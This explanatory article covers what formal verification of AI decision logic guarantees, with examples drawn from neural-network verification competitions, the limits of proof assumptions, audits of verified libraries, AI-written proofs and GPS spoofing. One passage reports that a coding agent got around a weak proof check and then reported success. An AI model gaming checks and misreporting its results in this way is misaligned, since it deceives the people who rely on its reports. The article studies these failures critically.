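# What formal verification of AI decisions guarantees when inputs, networks and infrastructure are unverified

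## How decision logic is formally verified

Formal verification uses machine-checked mathematics to prove that a model of a system satisfies a stated property in every case the model covers. Engineers use it on integrated circuits, operating-system kernels, compilers and cryptographic code. Researchers now also apply it to decision logic, the part of a system that turns inputs into an action. Decision logic can be a set of rules, a controller in a car, a neural network, or a check that an AI agent's commands must pass.

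A verification task has three parts: a model of the system (S), a model of its environment (E), and a property, or specification (Φ), that states exactly what must hold. A program called a verifier checks whether S, running in E, satisfies Φ.

*ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) describes a small example from an annual comparison of verification tools. S is a neural network with five layers of 20 neurons that runs a car's adaptive cruise control. Ten times a second, it receives the set speed, the desired time gap, the car's own speed, the distance to the car in front and the difference in speed, and it outputs an acceleration command. E consists of equations of motion for both cars and a scenario. The lead car starts at a position from 90 to 110 with a speed from 32 to 32.2, and the following car starts at a position from 10 to 11 with a speed from 30 to 30.2.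 The lead car then brakes with a command of −2. Φ requires the gap to stay at least 10 plus 1.4 times the following car's speed for the next five seconds.

A "yes" from the verifier means that Φ holds for all of the infinitely many combinations of starting values in those intervals. The gap is therefore guaranteed to stay safe only if the real situation matches S and E. The guarantee doesn't cover a lead car that brakes at −3, the sixth second, or a radar that misjudges the distance, since in E the network always receives the true distance. A "no" usually comes with a counterexample, which consists of specific starting values and the run that follows from them. The verifier answers "unknown" when it runs out of time or its approximations are too coarse. A verifier is sound if it never reports that a false property is true.

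Testing covers only the cases someone tried. A million simulated braking manoeuvres leave infinitely many starting positions untested, and a single colour image of 1000 by 600 pixels can take 256 to the power 1,800,000 different values. Dolcetti, Arceri and colleagues, in *On the Verification of ML Systems and Models*, call testing necessary but insufficient. This seems right, because a failed test settles the matter with far less effort than a proof attempt, but a passed test does not rule out violations elsewhere. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, report on a benchmark whose designers planted violations that standard search methods rarely find. Among its 60 properties, the overall winner, a verifier named α,β-CROWN, found 45 violations, while SuperSimple, a baseline tool that searches for violations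 by following the network's gradients, found none.

*From Vibe Coding to Vibe Proving* (Vojdani, 2026) attributes the effort of proof to modelling, in which someone has to write down S, E and Φ.

### Four methods

Model checking suits logic with a finite number of states, such as a protocol or an approval workflow. The tool starts from the initial state, computes every state that one step can reach, and repeats until no new states appear. For example, a payment process with three yes-or-no facts (requested, approved and paid) has eight possible combinations. If approval requires a request and payment requires approval, the tool reaches only four of them. None of the four is "paid but never approved", so the property that every payment is approved holds. If the tool had reached that state, the path to it would be the counterexample. The number of combinations grows quickly, and forty such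 facts allow about a trillion, so practical tools use formulas that each represent a large set of states.

Theorem proving can verify systems with an unlimited number of states. A person or an AI system writes the argument in a formal language such as Lean, and a small program confirms that each step follows from the definitions, axioms and earlier steps. These arguments rely heavily on induction. For example, a property holds for transaction logs of any length if it holds for the empty log and adding an entry preserves it. In *The proof is in the spec*, Tolmach and Klaus (2026) give two well-known results. The microkernel seL4, about 8,700 lines of C, has been proved to do exactly what its specification states for every input, which took years of expert effort. CompCert, a C compiler, has been proved to translate each language construct correctly, and induction extends this result to whole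 programs.

Constraint solving verifies a system by searching for a violation of Φ. A satisfiability modulo theories (SMT) solver takes a list of constraints over numbers and yes-or-no facts, and either finds values that satisfy all of them or establishes that no such values exist. The user gives it the system together with the *negation* of Φ. Suppose a rule lets an agent send an email if the recipient is internal or the user has confirmed, and Φ forbids confidential files from leaving the company. The solver looks for an email that the rule allows, with an external recipient and a confidential file, and finds one that the user confirmed. After an engineer adds the condition "internal recipient or no confidential file", the constraints contradict each other, which proves that the new rule satisfies Φ.

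The same approach works in principle on neural networks. Their most common building block, the rectified linear unit (ReLU), leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero, so each ReLU can be either on or off. A network with 300 ReLUs has up to 2³⁰⁰ on-off patterns. Solvers rule out most patterns without checking them individually, but the problem is NP-complete, and every known method takes exponential time in the worst case.

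Bound propagation pushes a whole set of inputs through the network at once and keeps, at every step, a range that is certain to contain the true values. A network with one input x, two ReLU neurons and one output y is small enough to do by hand:

- h₁ = max(0, x)
- h₂ = max(0, x − 1)
- y = h₁ − h₂

Suppose x can be anywhere between 0 and 2, and Φ is the requirement that y never exceed 1.5. The crudest method computes an interval for each quantity. h₁ lies between 0 and 2, and h₂ lies between 0 and 1 because x − 1 lies between −1 and 1. Subtracting the smallest h₂ from the largest h₁ gives an upper limit of 2 for y, and subtracting the largest h₂ from the smallest h₁ gives a lower limit of −1. The upper limit is above 1.5, so the result is "unknown". But no input produces y = 2, because that would require h₁ = 2 and h₂ = 0 together, and h₁ is 2 only at x = 2, where h₂ is 1. The method overestimates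 the upper limit because the intervals don't record that both neurons depend on the same x.

Linear bound propagation keeps that dependence. On this range h₁ equals x, and h₂ = max(0, x − 1) is at least x − 1. So y is at most x − (x − 1) = 1, and Φ holds for every x in the range. For the lower bound, h₂ is at most x/2, the straight line joining its end values, so y is at least x/2, which is at least 0. The bounds 0 and 1 happen to be exact.

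In deeper networks, some looseness in the bounds remains at each layer and accumulates. Verifiers then split the problem into pieces, a technique known as branch and bound. Cutting the example at x = 1 leaves two halves in which each ReLU is either always active or always inactive, with y = x on the left and y = 1 on the right. Each cut tightens the bounds but may double the number of pieces. Other tools replace intervals with more expressive shapes, such as zonotopes. *Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs* (2026) defines a zonotope as the set of points reached by starting at a centre point and adding fixed directions, each scaled by a factor between −1 and 1. Neurons that share a factor vary together, so the zonotope preserves the dependence between them.

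Without splitting, bound methods are sound but incomplete. They never miss a violation, but they can raise false alarms, as the interval calculation just did. Complete methods settle every question given enough time, but in practice they often run out of time.

### The decision logic people verify

Rule sets are the easiest decision logic to verify because their conditions refer to a fixed list of fields, a solver can analyze those conditions exactly, and a proof covers every combination of field values.

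For small neural controllers, it matters whether the proof covers the network alone or the loop it sits in. Closed-loop verification analyses the controller together with a model of the physical system it steers. In the cruise-control example, the verifier passes its sets of possible states through the network 50 times in five simulated seconds, alternating with the equations of motion, and any overestimate carries into the next round. That partly explains the narrow starting intervals. Sasaki and colleagues also describe a benchmark aircraft collision-avoidance system made of nine networks, one for each previous advisory, each with five hidden layers of 20 neurons. The aircraft must not come within 100 feet vertically and 500 feet horizontally of an intruder.

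For agents built on language models, engineers can verify a policy check around the model, such as the email rule above. In the proof, the language model is part of E and can issue any command, so the result holds whatever the model does, as long as every command passes through the check. The result also depends on the fields that the check reads being correct. If nobody marked a confidential file as confidential, the email goes out.

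The language model itself is left unverified because verification methods do not yet scale to it. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁴⁷ texts of ten tokens, too many to check one by one. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) notes that a sound verifier treating the model as a black box must, in the worst case, query a number of texts proportional to the whole set. Methods that analyse the model's internals do better, but not by enough. *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ladner and Althoff, 2026) analyses language models one layer at a time because verifiers cannot yet handle the full model. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reports end-to-end results for GPT-2 small, a 2019 model with 124 million parameters, but the perturbations are tiny shifts in the numbers that encode each word. At the radii the paper highlights,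 these shifts are 3–7% of the distance to the nearest different token, by the paper's own calibration. The end-to-end certificates also rely on a sampled error estimate with a safety factor, which is weaker than a closed-form bound.

Verification tools can handle a small classifier that screens text before it reaches a larger model, and the competition includes one. It has 128 hidden neurons and takes as input 30 numbers that a separate language model computes from a sentence. For each sentence, the benchmark's designers generated rephrasings, found the smallest box containing their numerical encodings, and asked whether the classifier gives the right answer everywhere in the box. The two best tools settled all 1,080 questions and found that the classifier gives a wrong answer somewhere in the box in 662 of them. Some of those failures may occur at points that don't correspond to any real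 sentence. The proofs also don't cover the language model that produces the encodings.

### How large a network

Eleven teams entered the 2026 competition. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, by Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), reports eight teams for the year before. The networks in the 2026 competition ranged from about 100 parameters to 138 million. The table gives α,β-CROWN's results on six benchmarks.

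| Benchmark | Parameters per network | Proved | Violated | Unsettled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text filter (safeNLP) | 4,000 | 418 | 662 | 0 |
| Aircraft turn advisories (ACAS Xu) | 13,000 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| Traffic signs, binarised networks | 0.9–1.8 million | 0 | 36 | 9 |
| Image classifiers (CIFAR-100) | 2.5–3.8 million | 127 | 33 | 40 |
| Image classifier (VGGNet16) | 138 million | 18 | 0 | 0 |

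A network's size is a poor guide to how hard it is to verify. The winner had no trouble with the largest network, but 77 questions about transformers two thousand times smaller remained open, because attention layers involve operations that are harder to bound than ReLU. (The transformer and CIFAR-100 benchmarks exclude questions that a basic method could already prove, so those rows understate success on ordinary inputs.) The scope of a proof matters more than the parameter count. Each VGGNet16 property covers only one photograph and small changes to it, from a single pixel up to all 150,528 input values. The aircraft properties cover whole regions of possible encounters, which is feasible because the network has only five inputs.

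The properties verified for images are modest because no formula defines what a stop sign looks like. *Science of Safe AI* (2025), the report of a US National Science Foundation workshop, lists such semantic properties among the things formal verification often cannot handle. Researchers instead verify a property that can be written as a formula, such as that small changes to a given image do not change its label.

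A tool named ACT reported proofs of all 200 transformer properties and took first place on that benchmark, but this result deserves suspicion. The rules accept a reported proof unless another tool produces a valid counterexample, and the benchmark's designers had already removed most properties with known counterexamples. ACT also received ten penalties for wrong or unsupported verdicts on other benchmarks, compared with one for the competition's winner and 94 for the fourth-placed tool. The reliability of a reported proof therefore depends on whether the tool is correct and how it handles rounding. Ladner and colleagues name independently checkable proofs as a longer-term goal for the competition.

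### Safety and liveness

A safety property requires that something bad never happen, for example that no confidential file leaves the company. A liveness property requires that something good eventually happen, for example that every approved payment eventually goes out. A finite recording of the system can refute the safety property by showing a leaked file, but it cannot show that a payment will never go out. To refute the liveness property, a model checker instead looks for a loop in which the system can run forever without paying.

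One of the closed-loop benchmarks has a cart on a spring. Its two specifications require the cart's state to stay inside a box for 20 seconds and to reach a target region within five. The deadline makes the second formally a safety property, although it sounds like liveness, because five seconds of recording are enough to refute it. Proving safety without a time limit requires an invariant, which is a set of states that contains nothing bad and that the system cannot leave in a single step. The competition had twelve such questions, for networks of 1,000 to 4,000 parameters. Three tools settled all twelve, with six properties proved and six violated.

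A policy check that blocks every command satisfies any requirement that forbidden commands never run. Ruling out such a check requires a liveness property, and liveness proofs usually need further assumptions, for example that the network eventually delivers each message.

### Cheaper proofs

Writing proofs used to take the most effort, and in 2026 AI systems sharply reduced that effort. Two researchers used Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, to build the verifier Vibecheck in about two months. It came second in the neural-network competition, with 2,279 points to the winner's 2,344 and no penalties for wrong verdicts. Tolmach and Klaus report that an Anthropic engineer used a couple of short prompts to have the company's Opus 5.5 model formalise its agent software in Lean, which led to 16 sets of bug fixes. Larger efforts include the verification of the messaging app Signal, described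 in the talk *Provably Safe AI*.

Now that proofs take little effort to construct, the main difficulty is getting the model, the specification and the assumptions right. For a shared queue, someone must decide whether memory allocation can fail and which operations are atomic before a proof means anything. AI systems are less reliable at this than at constructing proofs. When researchers asked Claude for a formal model of how the database Etcd keeps its copies in agreement, it essentially returned the protocol from the original academic paper. The model passed every check but bore little resemblance to Etcd's code. Formal models written by leading AI systems scored near 100% on syntax but only about 46% on agreement with the software they were supposed to describe.

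## What a proof guarantees, and where verified systems have failed

Every formal verification result is a conditional guarantee that a property holds if certain assumptions hold. An assumption is anything the proof uses without establishing it, for example that a distance sensor is accurate to within a metre, or that the model of a database matches its code. People often shorten the result to "the system is verified", which leaves out both the assumptions and the property. In *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, Keles (2026) wants to abolish the phrase "formally verified software" and have people name the proved properties instead. He thinks the phrase was tolerable when each proof took years and specialists reviewed it closely. He guesses that AI has since multiplied the volume of such software perhaps a thousandfold, which is too much for specialists to review that closely.

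### A braking rule with a proof

A car approaches a stationary obstacle from far away at v = 20 m/s (72 km/h). It can brake at a = 8 m/s². A sensor measures the distance to the obstacle to within ε = 1 m. Measurements take time to reach the brakes, so the command in force at any moment is based on a measurement up to δ = 0.1 s old. The data age is the time between a measurement and the moment the action based on it takes effect. The rule is to brake whenever the reported distance is 28 m or less.

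The threshold of 28 m is the sum of three distances:

- v²/(2a) = 400/16 = 25 m, which the car needs to stop
- vδ = 20 × 0.1 = 2 m, which it covers while the data ages
- ε = 1 m, by which the sensor may overstate the distance

We can prove that the car never drives into the obstacle. Whenever it isn't braking, its current command is based on a measurement at most 0.1 s old that reported more than 28 m. The true distance when the measurement was taken was more than 27 m, and the car has come at most 2 m closer since then, so more than 25 m remain. Because this is true at every moment before braking starts, at least 25 m remain when it does start, which is the distance the car needs to stop. In the worst case it stops just touching the obstacle, so a real design would add a margin.

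The argument covers every combination of errors and delays within the limits, including errors that change from one measurement to the next. But besides ε and δ, it relies on the obstacle staying where it is, the road providing enough grip, and the computer comparing the reported distance with 28. Such assumptions fall into four groups, which the table lists for the braking rule and for the check on an AI agent's emails. That check lets a message through only if the recipient is internal or no confidential file is attached.

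| Group | What has to be true | Braking rule | Email check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specification | The property and the model of the surroundings match what people care about | The obstacle stays still, and the road allows 8 m/s² | Files can leave the company only by email |
| Inputs | The facts that the logic reads are accurate | The sensor error is at most 1 m | Someone has marked every confidential file |
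| Transmission | Data and commands arrive complete and in time | The data age is at most 0.1 s | Every email passes through the check, and nobody swaps the attachment afterwards |
| Platform | The machine does what the model describes | The processor compares numbers correctly, and the brakes obey | The server runs the same rule that engineers proved |

The trusted computing base is the hardware, software and definitions that must be correct for a proof to apply to the running system. It includes the platform, the written specification and the program that checks the proof. Developers can shrink it by moving parts of it into the formal model, as one operating-system kernel's developers did with power cycles.

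### When an assumption is false

If an assumption is false, the property is unproved but may still hold. Suppose the sensor overstates the distance by 2 m, twice the permitted error, so the proof doesn't apply. With fresh data, the car starts braking 26 m from the obstacle and still stops 1 m short of it. With data that is 0.1 s old, it starts braking at 24 m and hits the obstacle at √(400 − 2 × 8 × 24) = 4 m/s.

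Sometimes a false assumption makes a collision certain. On a wet road that limits braking to 5 m/s², the car needs 40 m to stop. Even with fresh data and a sensor that errs on the safe side, it starts braking no more than 29 m from the obstacle, so it always hits it. This conclusion comes from a new calculation with a different assumption about the road, and the original proof remains valid whether or not real roads are wet.

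Engineers can make the assumptions easier to satisfy. If they allow an error of 3 m and a data age of 0.3 s, the threshold becomes 25 + 6 + 3 = 34 m. The proof then applies in more situations, but the car brakes earlier, and more often for objects that turn out not to be in its way.

A conditional guarantee also puts an upper limit on the risk of a collision, because the car can collide only if at least one assumption is false. If all the assumptions hold on all but at most one approach in 100,000, the car collides on at most one approach in 100,000. That failure rate has to come from measurements of sensors, networks and roads, not from the proof. An assumption monitor, a program that checks the assumptions while the car is driving, can detect some failures as they happen.

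Assumptions can also contradict each other, which is easy to overlook. No situation then satisfies all of them, so any property counts as true because there are no cases in which it could fail. A typing error that set ε to −1 m would do this, since no error can have a size of −1 m or less. A verifier would then confirm both that the car never crashes and that it always crashes. Engineers guard against this by having the tool find at least one run that satisfies every assumption, or by deliberately adding a fault to the system to check whether the proof fails.

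### Faults outside the proved code

Audits of verified software give some idea of which assumptions fail in practice. One of the most informative concerns lean-zip, an implementation of the zlib compression library. Ten AI agents wrote it in Lean and proved it correct. According to one of its main theorems, compressing any data smaller than a gigabyte and then decompressing the result returns the original data. (Two functions that merely copied their input would satisfy this theorem too, so on its own it doesn't establish that lean-zip makes anything smaller.)

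The blog post *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes an attack on lean-zip in April 2026. A programmer removed all theorems and documentation from the code before giving it to a Claude agent, so that signs of verification wouldn't lead the agent to give up. The agent ran 16 fuzzers, which are programs that feed software many altered inputs to detect crashes. They completed 105,823,818 runs in about 19 hours. The runs revealed no memory fault in lean-zip's own code, but they led to the discovery of two bugs that the proofs didn't cover.

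The first was in the archive parser, which no proof covered. The parser reads the header of a ZIP file, which gives the size of the compressed data, and it requested that much memory without checking the figure against the size of the file. A 156-byte file whose header gave a size of several exabytes made the program run out of memory and crash.

The second bug was in the Lean runtime, the C++ code that compiled Lean programs use for tasks such as allocating memory. To store an array of n bytes, the runtime reserves 24 + n bytes. The addition uses 64-bit numbers, which start again from zero at 2⁶⁴, so for n = 2⁶⁴ − 1 the runtime reserves only 23 bytes. The program then reads up to n bytes into that space and overwrites whatever lies beyond it. Every version of Lean 4 up to that time contained the bug, so it affected far more software than lean-zip. Proofs about Lean programs assume that the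 runtime is correct, so this failure belongs to the platform group.

The clean result for the verified code comes only from testing, but it agrees with a 2011 study cited in the post. Yang and colleagues tested compilers with Csmith, a generator of random C programs. In CompCert, the verified C compiler, they found bugs in the unverified front end but none in the verified optimisation passes.

*The strengths and limits of formal verification* (Bhargavan, 2026) describes nine years of bugs in HACL*, a cryptographic library whose code runs in Firefox and Linux. Its developers verified 245,000 lines in the language F*, from which their tools generate 135,000 lines of C and assembly. Another 1,800 lines of unverified C, about 1% as much as the generated code, connect the library to each platform. Over the nine years, the developers twice discovered that a specification was wrong. More often,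 users found bugs in the unverified C, for example in how it handled byte order on platforms that the project didn't test.

Bhargavan helped build HACL*, so this is a developer's account and not an independent audit. He also advises reviewers to concentrate on the unverified parts, which is sensible but means fewer people look for bugs in the verified parts. The lean-zip experiment avoided this bias by hiding from the agent which parts had proofs, and the result was the same.

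### Wrong specifications and skipped proofs

Bhargavan is also the chief research scientist of Cryspen, which develops libcrux, a newer cryptographic library written in Rust. In February 2026 Symbolic Software, a security firm, published five vulnerabilities in libcrux and related libraries. One was a 32-bit message counter that returns to zero without raising an error after about four billion messages. The encryption then reuses numbers that it must use only once, which can let an attacker forge or read messages. Bhargavan's article acknowledged two recent bugs, both in unverified parts of libcrux, and stated that "no bugs have been found in the verified code". Symbolic Software responded by reporting three errors in the proofs and specifications for ML-KEM, a standard method for two parties to agree on a secret key that a quantum computer should not be able to recover.

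The clearest of the three is a rounding error. ML-KEM compresses numbers to d bits. To decompress a number y, the standard multiplies it by 3329, divides by 2ᵈ and rounds to the nearest integer. A program that can only round down gets the same result by adding half the divisor, 2ᵈ⁻¹, before dividing. Cryspen's specification instead added 1664, which is the right amount for compression, where the divisor is 3329. For d = 1 and y = 1, the standard gives (3329 + 1)/2 = 1665, while the specification gave (3329 + 1664)/2, or 2496 after rounding down. For four of the five values of d that Symbolic Software lists, the two formulas disagree on every input, as it claims. It claims the same for d = 11, but there they agree on 1,408 of the 2,048 possible inputs, including zero.

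The second error is in the specification of encryption, which adds two polynomials in different representations without first converting one of them. The third is a lemma that numbers between 0 and 4095 fit into a single bit.

By Symbolic Software's own account, libcrux's Rust code gets both the rounding and the conversion right, so neither specification error harmed users. It is still worrying that nobody noticed the errors. A proof tool should report a mismatch when it compares correct code with a wrong specification, but the build settings made the tool accept the relevant modules without checking them. Symbolic Software found no automated run in the project that turned on the checks for the module with the false lemma, although the project's status table listed that module as fully verified.

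Bhargavan's article doesn't address these three errors, because he wrote it before Symbolic Software published them. He says there that only some of libcrux has proofs, that the repository documents which parts do, and that every change must pass verification again before the team accepts it. The last two claims are hard to reconcile with the settings that Symbolic Software reproduces. The companies were already in dispute over how Symbolic Software had disclosed the earlier vulnerabilities, so its commentary calls for some caution, but anyone can check the formulas. Whether the errors count as bugs "in the verified code" depends partly on what "verified" means. A proof that no tool has checked guarantees nothing, so one could say that these modules were never verified, but users had only the status table to go by, and it listed them as verified.

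AI-written software has similar problems. *The Prover Is the Judge* (2026) lists defects that proof did not catch in security software that coding agents wrote in Ada/SPARK, a language with its own proof tools. They include an encoder that was correct for only one set of parameters and a transposed key derivation that passed every proof obligation. In another case, an agent got around a weak check and reported success.

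Even a correct specification may describe a different program from the one that runs. Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026) describes a tool that produces a cryptographic proof that a particular language model generated a particular reply. Its developers proved in Lean that the protocol is sound, but they don't promise that the Lean definition matches the research paper or the running code. They wrote a slow checking program in Lean, to which the theorem applies, and a fast one in C++ for daily use. The two agreed on every test proof, which is evidence that the fast one is correct but doesn't prove it.

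### Errors in the proof checker

The proof checker, which in Lean is the kernel, can also have bugs. If a bug let someone derive a contradiction, the kernel would accept proofs of anything, since every statement follows from a contradiction. A human author is unlikely to hit on such a bug by accident, but the risk is higher with an AI system that tries enormous numbers of arguments until the kernel accepts one. Keles notes that people now discuss new Lean proofs with this possibility in mind.

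The usual remedy is to run the proof through a second checker written by someone else. ENTER.CO's *Claude ayudó a probar la hipótesis de Riemann* reports on an extreme case. In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, published a proof of the Riemann hypothesis in 17 million lines of Lean, which no human had read in full. Reviewers rebuilt it on an isolated machine, obtained an identical file, and confirmed that its five central theorems use only three standard axioms. Two independently written checkers, nanoda and con-leche, also accepted the proof. A bug in Lean's kernel could have produced a false result only if both of these checkers had accepted it too. The two checkers also come with a formal proof that they cannot accept a false theorem, but that proof rests on assumptions of its own, for instance about the logic it is written in.

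A second kernel doesn't help if the theorem has the wrong statement. Lean users can check for this with a tool named comparator, which compares a finished theorem's statement with a trusted reference. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* describes its use on a proof that Claude agents produced in just under two weeks. Mathlib, the main library of mathematics in Lean, already contained a statement of Fermat's Last Theorem, and comparator confirmed that the statement the agents had proved was the same. No library contains a reference statement of what it means for a messaging app to be secure or for a car to drive safely, so someone has to write that specification and other people have to read it.

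### What the large proofs of autumn 2026 cover

Two projects from that autumn applied AI-written proofs to widely used software. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes the first, in which Anthropic and the verification company Theorem had Claude prove security properties of 123 open-source libraries. The libraries came from OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that runs fuzzers on open-source code. Each has one or more entry points, small test programs that pass a fuzzer's data to the library. Claude turned these tests into theorems about all inputs up to a certain size.

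EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports proofs that, for every input below 64 MB, the program exits normally, without a crash, a memory-safety error or a failed assertion. This is useful because attackers often exploit memory errors, but it does not guarantee correct output. An image decoder that turned every picture into a black square would satisfy it. Estimates of the proofs' length differ widely. Smith's *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (2026) gives 180 million lines, while Keles mentions a billion. The length matters little to a user, since the proof checker Rocq checked the proofs.

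The proofs are about compiled machine code, so a compiler bug can't invalidate them. They also cover everything the compiler put into the program. Such a proof about lean-zip would have included the runtime and would have failed at the addition 24 + n. But as Keles points out, the models of the processor and of how Linux runs a program are part of the trusted computing base, and they need to be checked separately.

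The model describes a RISC-V processor, and RBC-Ukraine's *Скрытые ошибки в ПО* adds that the proofs cover only single-threaded, statically linked programs. Most servers and phones have x86 or Arm processors, and a compiler produces different instructions for them from the same source code. The theorems therefore don't strictly apply to the copies of these libraries that most people run. The bugs Claude found along the way probably affect those copies, since many bugs come from the source code. One of them, in an image decoder, appears only with an input of about 64 MB and more than 2 GB of memory, which helps explain why years of fuzzing had missed it.

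The second project proved more ambitious properties for a smaller amount of software. Kohli and Chaudhuri (2026), in *Formal Verification of Signal's Protocol with Gemini*, present AlphaProof Code, a system of AI agents at Google DeepMind that verified the core cryptographic protections of the messaging app Signal. It proved, among other properties, that messages stay confidential, that the two parties are who they claim to be, and that a temporary break-in exposes only some of the messages. The proof is about libsignal, Signal's cryptographic library, compiled for Arm processors running Linux. According to EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Uses AlphaProof Code to Verify a Compiled Signal Harness* (2026), it covers a test program for one-to-one sessions and messages, but not the rest of the library.

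Tom's Hardware's *Google DeepMind AI engineers conjure mathematical proof of Signal's encryption protocol* reports 1.2 million lines of Lean for the reasoning about the protocol and 5.3 million for showing that the machine instructions match the specification. (Kohli and Chaudhuri's own summary gives a lower figure, over three million.) Libnanews' *Signal* puts the part that people have to trust at about 26,000 lines, which state the security properties and describe how the machine works. That is 0.4% of the Tom's Hardware total but three times the length of the seL4 kernel, and an error in those lines could undermine everything that depends on them. The proof also assumes, without proving it, that each low-level cryptographic component meets a contract stating what it does.

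The researchers took precautions against a wrong specification. ETV Bharat's *AlphaProof Code* (2026) reports that human experts reviewed every part of the specification. The researchers also put two long-fixed bugs back into a copy of Signal's code, and the agents proved both altered versions insecure. This rules out the worst case, a specification so weak that any code would satisfy it. Two bugs are a small sample, though, and both were already known. The project took four weeks, and by the researchers' account most of the effort went into specifications. As Tom's Hardware points out, the proof probably wouldn't catch a version of the Signal app with extra code that copies people's messages, because the cryptographic library would still work exactly as specified.

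### Proofs about the physical world

In the Signal proof, the environment was a processor, whose behaviour engineers can describe exactly. People still disagree about whether proofs can also establish that an AI system is safe in the physical world. The best-known proposal, called guaranteed safe AI, has three parts: a mathematical model of the world (E), a specification of what counts as safe (Φ), and a verifier that proves that the AI system meets the specification within the model. Every verification task has these parts, but here E has to describe everything that could affect safety.

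Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintained the testing library Hypothesis, objects to this proposal in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*. He argues that it only moves the problem, because someone must still show that the world model is accurate enough, and he would prefer researchers to work out directly what could go wrong. His main example is a suggestion by Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro that DNA synthesis machines should have to prove that the DNA they make is safe for humans. Biologists don't know what much of the genetic material in the human body does, and Hatfield-Dodds estimates that such a proof would require a thousand years of progress in microbiology. Andrew Dickson similarly objects that physics, chemistry and biology have no complete set of symbolic rules from which a proof could start.

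Omohundro disagrees about physics. He argues that the Standard Model and general relativity together describe everything in ordinary human experience, and that each branch of engineering has formal models and design rules that build on them. His more important reply is that nobody needs to verify arbitrary systems. No program can decide for every other program whether it will ever stop, but engineers can restrict themselves to programs that they can prove will stop. In the same way, they can design machines so that a proof of safety exists. Omohundro focuses on infrastructure that AI systems can't attack successfully, such as software without security holes and hardware that doesn't leak secrets. An untrusted AI could do the design work, as long as it supplies a proof that a simple, trusted program can check.

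Other critics accept that the fundamental laws may be known but doubt that knowing them helps. Engineers use different approximations for optical fibres, friction and semiconductors. They choose them by experiment and add generous margins for effects the approximations miss. Someone who knew only quantum field theory, and had never seen water freeze, could not work out what kinds of ice form under pressure.

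The braking example supports the critics on this point. The proof assumes that the car can brake at 8 m/s². Engineers measure that number with particular tyres on particular roads rather than deriving it from particle physics, and it is wrong when the road is wet. So even if the laws of physics are complete, the proof is only as reliable as that measurement.

Omohundro's point about design seems right for properties of the machine itself. A proof can establish that a controller never runs two motors in opposite directions, and the results of 2026 suggest that such proofs will become routine. It is much harder to prove that a machine causes no harm anywhere else. One critic gives the example of a program that sends normal requests over the internet and triggers an unknown bug in a database server. A proof that ruled this out would need a model of every server the program might reach.

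Hatfield-Dodds's further objection concerns competition. He favours using AI to write verified software, but he doesn't expect such software to match machine learning at the tasks machine learning does best. People will therefore keep using systems that nobody can verify, and someone will have to deal with the remaining risks in other ways. He also thinks restricting AI to the role of a tool is unstable, because a user can turn the tool into an agent by repeatedly asking it for the best next action and carrying that action out.

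No one can write down Φ for the DNA machine because no known formula separates harmful sequences from harmless ones. Engineers could still follow Omohundro's advice and build a synthesiser that makes only sequences from an approved list. Biologists would have to decide what belongs on the list. A proof could guarantee that the machine never makes anything else, as long as nobody tampers with the hardware.

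## Sensor readings that are wrong, forged or outside the proved range

The proof of the braking rule assumes that the sensor overstates the distance to the obstacle by at most 1 m. Suppose a fault makes it overstate by 5 m. At 20 m/s, the car brakes when the reported distance reaches 28 m, but the obstacle is actually 23 m away. If the reading is also 0.1 s old, which the proof allows, the car has moved another 2 m closer and starts braking at 21 m. It needs 25 m to stop, so it hits the obstacle at √(400 − 2 × 8 × 21) = 8 m/s, or about 29 km/h. The computer compared the reported distance with 28 m and sent the brake command as the model in the proof describes, so an engineer looking for the cause of the crash would find no error in the decision logic.

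### Well-formed, authentic and accurate

Engineers can check whether an input is well-formed, authentic and accurate. A well-formed input has the right format and units and lies in the permitted range. An authentic input comes unaltered from its supposed source. An accurate input matches the real world to within the stated error. The braking proof needs accurate distances, but accuracy is the hardest quality to check because the computer has no true distance to compare with the reading.

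| Reading | Well-formed | Authentic | Accurate |
|---|---|---|---|
| −40 m from the car's own sensor | No | Yes | No |
| A signed 33 m from a faulty sensor, with the obstacle 28 m away | Yes | Yes | No |
| A false satellite position from an attacker's transmitter | Yes | No | No |
| A correct distance from a device that nobody authorised | Yes | No | Yes |

Digital signatures protect the authenticity of sensor readings. The sensor holds a secret key and uses it to compute a short code from each reading. The car's computer checks the code, and the check fails if someone without the key has changed even one digit. A successful check therefore shows that the key holder produced exactly this reading. But a sensor that is off by 5 m also signs its wrong readings, and they pass the check.

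A GPS receiver works out its position from the arrival times of radio signals from at least four satellites. An attacker can jam these signals with noise, which leaves the receiver without a position, but software easily notices that. An attacker can also spoof the signals by broadcasting imitations with slightly different timing. The receiver then computes a false but plausible position in the usual format, with no error message.

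In December 2025, India's civil aviation minister, Ram Mohan Naidu, told parliament that some flights had reported GPS spoofing near Delhi's Indira Gandhi airport while using satellite-based procedures to approach runway 10. The crews used contingency procedures, and the spoofing did not affect flights to runways with conventional ground-based navigation aids. A proof about the aircraft's approach software would not have protected these flights, because it would have had to assume that the position data was accurate.

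Signing the receiver's output would not have helped either, because a signature protects each position only on its way from the receiver to the autopilot. The forgery happens earlier, on the radio link, so the receiver would sign a false position and the autopilot would accept it. Similarly, a camera can sign an authentic image of a road sign that someone has altered with stickers.

### What "for every input in D" leaves out

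Theorems about decision logic often have the form "for every input in D, the output satisfies Φ", where D is a set of inputs that an engineer chose. For the braking rule, D might contain all reported distances from 0 to 200 m. Software can reject any reading outside D before it reaches the logic. The theorem "the computer brakes whenever the reported distance is 28 m or less" then covers every reading that gets through. The theorem "the car never hits the obstacle" also needs an assumption about how much the reported distance can differ from the true one. The range check can't ensure that this assumption holds, because a reading of 33 m is in D whether the obstacle is 33 m or 28 m away.

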